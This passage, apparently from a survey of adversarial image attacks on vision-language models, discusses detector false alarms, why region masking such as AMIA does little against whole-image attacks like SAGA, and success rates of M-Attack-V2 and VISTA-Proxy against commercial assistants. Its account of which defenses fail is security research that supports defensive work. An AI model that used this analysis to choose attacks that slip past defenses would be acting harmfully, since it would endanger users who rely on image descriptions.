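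Even a good detector produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of normal images. It would flag about 100 normal images for each attack it caught. This favours designs like VALD's, in which a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

### Masking suspicious regions

If an attack changes only part of the picture, a defender can try to cover that part. *AMIA* (2025) automatically masks parts of the image and also has the model analyse the intention behind the image and text together. It lowers average accuracy on ordinary tasks by only about 2%. However, it is designed to stop jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce harmful content, and the intention analysis is essential to its results. That analysis has little to detect when an attack produces a false but harmless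 description of a dog.

Masking is also a weak defense against SAGA. The attack's last stages cover the whole image, so hiding a few regions leaves much of the perturbation in place. Hiding the most important regions would also damage normal answers, as it did in the *AnswerMap* experiment. Masking should work better against attacks confined to a few small patches.

### Exposure outside the laboratory

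A false description matters most when nobody compares it with the picture. A blind person may rely on it to identify a medicine, a marketplace may use it to screen listings, and a software agent may act on it without human review.

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on chest X-rays and overhead photographs. It succeeded on 97% of the X-rays against GPT-4o and 83% against Claude 3.7, and on 93% and 73% of the photographs, respectively. But they kept the same everyday targets, so a success meant that the model described an X-ray as something like a street scene or a meal, which a doctor would notice at once. A believable change of diagnosis would be far more dangerous, but it might be harder to achieve because the attack would have to alter one medical detail and leave the rest of the description intact.

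*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) found that vision-language models resisted attacks on vehicle perception much better than conventional networks, even without adversarial training. This is encouraging for defense against attacks on road scenes, but it doesn't show that these models resist perturbations computed on CLIP-style encoders.

Attackers usually don't know how a service will process their image or what the user will ask. Rewording the request for a description hardly changed VISTA-Proxy's success on Claude and Gemini, as on GPT-5. Resizing also had little effect, but the test enlarged small images of 224 × 224 pixels. Services may instead shrink a large phone photograph. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, much as a smoothing filter does, so it could weaken a perturbation spread over a full-size photograph more than enlarging did in the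 test.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 of VISTA-Proxy's images by hand to the ordinary websites of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and report an overall attack success rate of 92%. The same models averaged 79% in their main test, and the difference may be due to the images they selected. The websites' own processing evidently did not stop the attack on most of these images.
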